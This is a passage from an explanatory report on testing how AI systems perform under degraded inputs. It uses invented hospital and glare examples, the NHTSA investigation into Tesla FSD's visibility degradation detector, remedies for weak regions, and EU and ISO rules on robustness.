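Even an accurate map doesn't show which weak region to fix first. For that, the tester needs to know how often each configuration occurs and how much harm a failure there causes:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_c w_c\,[1-R(c)]\,h_c$$

Here *w_c* is the share of cases in configuration *c*, 1 − *R*(*c*) is the failure rate there, and *h_c* is the average harm per failure. In this invented example for the hospital model, harm is the delay in treating a patient.

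| Condition | Patients per 10,000 | Error rate | Errors | Average delay per error | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 9,000 | 6% | 540 | 0.5 hours | 270 hours |
| Blood tests missing | 900 | 14% | 126 | 4 hours | 504 hours |
| Monitor out for an hour | 90 | 40% | 36 | 1 hour | 36 hours |
| Blood tests missing and monitor out | 10 | 50% | 5 | 1 hour | 5 hours |

Missing blood tests cause the most harm, although the last row has the highest error rate and complete records produce the most errors. The delays differ because nurses check patients by hand during a monitor outage and soon notice a mistake, while nothing alerts them to a missing blood test. The last row would become the riskiest only if each of its errors caused a delay of about 100 hours.

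The frequencies used as weights can be less certain than the error rates. If a laboratory fault left 5,000 of the 10,000 patients without blood tests, the delay from that row would rise from 504 hours to 2,800. The hospital can recalculate the total with several plausible frequencies to see whether its priorities change. It also needs to allow for failures that happen close together, since 36 errors in one night are harder for staff to catch than 36 spread over a year.

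Weighting by frequency can justify leaving a rare group of people with very poor service. One safeguard is to set a minimum standard for every condition or group, whatever its weight. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, suggests that industry standards for high-risk uses should specify performance for the worst-off group and limit how much performance may fall when inputs are corrupted.

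### Tesla's camera-based driving system

A US investigation of Tesla concerns its Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, which may not detect when its own input is poor. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises, and it relies only on cameras to monitor the road. Tesla began moving away from combining cameras with radar in mid-2021, and introduced a degradation detector, software meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver.

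In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). By then it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and planned to look at six more recent incidents. In the crashes it had reviewed, the detector failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions,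 and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started developing an update to the detector on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. According to NHTSA, Tesla's analysis indicated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

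Tesla's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive, as Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, noted in a 2025 message to the company. Tesla's website also says that FSD doesn't make the car autonomous. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

Some of Tesla's public statements make stronger claims. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to the company in July, lists a post in which Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and another in which Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks whether these and 13 other examples are accurate and whether they imply that the system is more capable than it is. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red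 to yellow and removed its chime.

Tesla had until August 12 to answer NHTSA's 24 questions, but the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including those on the individual crashes and on photon counting. By early December 2026, the agency had not announced a defect finding or a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that this stage usually takes up to 18 months and ends with the agency either closing the case or pushing for a recall. On that schedule, a decision would come by about September 2027.

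The agency has described what happened in the crashes it reviewed, and says the data "raise concerns" about the detector, both as first released and as later updated. It still calls the defect "alleged", although Electrek's article describes the agency as having "found" that the detector fails. The agency's documents don't establish that an earlier warning would have prevented any particular crash, or that FSD crashes more often in glare than a human driver does.

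Calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes requires the number of miles that cars drove with FSD in similar conditions. The July letter asks for miles by driving mode, month and model, but not by visibility. Dividing crashes in fog by all FSD miles would make the risk in fog look far too small. For example, if 1% of miles were foggy, two crashes per million foggy miles would become two per hundred million total miles.

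The crash count may also be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) also opened an audit because Tesla had submitted many crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Operators who check a map against field records can also undercount failures, because a crash that nobody labels as "fog" is left out of the count for the fog cell.

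### Remedies for a weak region

The remedy depends partly on whether the missing information can be recovered. At the two-test clinic, handling blanks better could prevent 30 points of the loss, but preventing the other 10 would require test A or another source of the same information.

*Retraining* helps with the avoidable part. The developer adds examples from the weak region, such as records with the same blanks or photographs taken into the sun. Taori and colleagues' findings suggest that varied real examples help more than heavier use of simulated noise. Retraining can also move a weak region elsewhere, so the developer has to test the new model across the map, including the parts where the old one did well. Some real examples from the weak region have to be kept out of training for this test.

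*A redundant input* can replace lost information if it doesn't fail at the same time. Suppose a car's camera and radar are each unusable on 1% of trips. If their failures are independent, the car loses both on 0.01% of trips. But if storms disable both on 0.2% of trips, it loses both at least 20 times as often. Engineers should therefore choose the second sensor by testing the pair in the conditions where the first one fails. They also have to check that the model uses the second sensor when the first fails, because a model trained on complete data may rely almost entirely on one of them.

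A backup sensor also cannot prevent some failures. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that monitor AI models for errors, gives the example of an overturned truck. Every sensor may detect the truck clearly, but the model may still not recognise it because overturned trucks were rare in its training data.

*Restricting the conditions of use* avoids a weak region instead of repairing it. The hospital could stop relying on its model once the monitor has been out for 20 minutes, the longest tested outage with accuracy above 75%. The system or its staff should be able to check the limit when they need to apply it. They can time a lost signal, but they can't check a limit such as "not in poor visibility" unless somebody defines and measures visibility.

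Restrictions create problems of their own. If the hospital turns the model off during an outage, nurses have to take over its work while they are already checking vital signs by hand. A limit can also become useless partway through a task. A delivery robot may leave in clear weather and meet fog ten minutes later, and a car on a motorway can't simply stop. Such systems need to detect when they have left their permitted conditions and have a safe action to take.

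### Why a detector needs its own map

A *degradation detector* checks for poor inputs or likely errors and, when it finds them, hands the task to a person, a backup or a simpler program. The detector is also a model or rule that can fail, and it can be weak in different conditions from the system it protects.

The table below gives an invented example in which a driving system approaches a stopped car in glare. A warning is usable if it arrives at least five seconds before the driver has to brake.

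| Glare | System misses the car | No usable warning | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2% | 80% | 1.8% |
| Moderate | 15% | 60% | 12% |
| Severe | 60% | 10% | 7% |

The car is most dangerous in moderate glare, even though the driving system is weakest in severe glare. When the sun washes out the whole picture, the detector almost always flags it. In moderate glare, the picture is clear enough to pass the detector's check but too degraded to show the stopped car reliably.

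A tester can't work out the last column from the two before it. If the failures were independent, both would happen in 9% of moderate-glare runs (0.15 × 0.6), and not 12%. They overlap more than that here because the system and the detector use the same camera. With failure rates *a* and *b*, the share of runs in which both fail can lie anywhere between two limits:

$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\le\; \text{both fail} \;\le\; \min(a,\,b)$$

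For moderate glare, the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 15%. Wei and colleagues use limits like these to work out what testers can and can't learn from separate sets of test results. To find the true figure, the tester has to record what the system and the detector each did on the same run.

The third column also combines missed and late detections, which need different fixes. Missed detections may need a more sensitive threshold or more training data, while late ones may need faster processing or a longer-range sensor.

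At high speed, a one-second delay in an alert can cause a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h enters fog in which a stopped car becomes visible at 100 metres. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², needs about 97 metres to stop. If the driver is looking elsewhere until an alert sounds one second after the stopped car becomes visible, the driver needs another 28 metres to stop and hits the stopped car.

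In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for something close to a map of FSD's detector. For each condition and severity in which the system hands control to the driver, it wants four intervals:

1. from the moment an obstruction to visibility first comes into view until the system recognises it,
2. from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged,
3. from first detection until any alert to the driver,
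4. from the alert until the system disengages.

It also asks which conditions the system can't recognise, and how many correct, missed and false detections two versions of the detector made. It asks how far away the driving system itself, FSD, can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. Where a condition varies in severity, Tesla has to give the measurements that define it, such as visibility range or fog density.

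Making a detector more sensitive reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. Suppose glare affects 1% of driving, and a detector raises an alarm in 90% of minutes with glare and 1% of minutes without it. In 10,000 minutes of driving, it raises 90 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Because more than half of the alarms are false, drivers may start to ignore them. The letter therefore also asks Tesla what it has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed detections.

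Some detectors hand a case to a person when the model's own confidence falls below a set threshold. Ferreira and colleagues warn that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, so their raw confidence scores aren't enough to detect failures. An accuracy map can also miss changes in how often these detectors hand cases over. For example, a classifier might be right about 90% of photographs with or without blur, while blur increases the share that fall below the confidence threshold from 5% to 40%. People would then have to deal with eight times as many handovers. A map of the whole system should show in each cell how many cases the system handled correctly, how many it handed over, and how many errors it let through.

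Many detectors look for inputs unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues argue that testers should instead judge a detector by whether it catches wrong predictions, because a model can handle an unusual input correctly and get a familiar one wrong. They also recommend testing the detector against every threat in the system's hazard analysis, because its success can vary with the cause of the error. For example, a detector that catches 95% of failures in glare may catch none when the camera repeats an old frame, since that frame looks clear.

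Detecting a fault is only useful if the response works. A driver has to notice the alert, understand it and regain control, so the test needs real people who aren't expecting the fault. A hospital model might hand over by messaging a nurse to check the patient. The tester should then measure how long the check takes when 50 patients lose their readings at once.

Monitoring has to continue after release. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* recommends publishing a system's supported conditions, known failures and the changes that would trigger a new evaluation. For example, a developer could repeat the tests after replacing a camera, or when the share of records without a blood test doubles.

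### Law and standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or as part of some medical devices, to be appropriately accurate and robust and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers can use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve this, and must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold and doesn't require a robustness map. It mostly doesn't apply to cars because separate EU vehicle rules cover them.

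When the EU passed the Act in 2024, Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Developers should check the Act's current text for the date that applies to their system.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series gives guidance on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network's behaviour stays within set limits for every input in a given range. Following the series is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

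In the United States, NHTSA can demand test results once it has opened a defect investigation. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA warns that failing to answer fully could bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA also asks Tesla, for each change it has made to the detector, whether it intends to file a safety recall and, if not, why.
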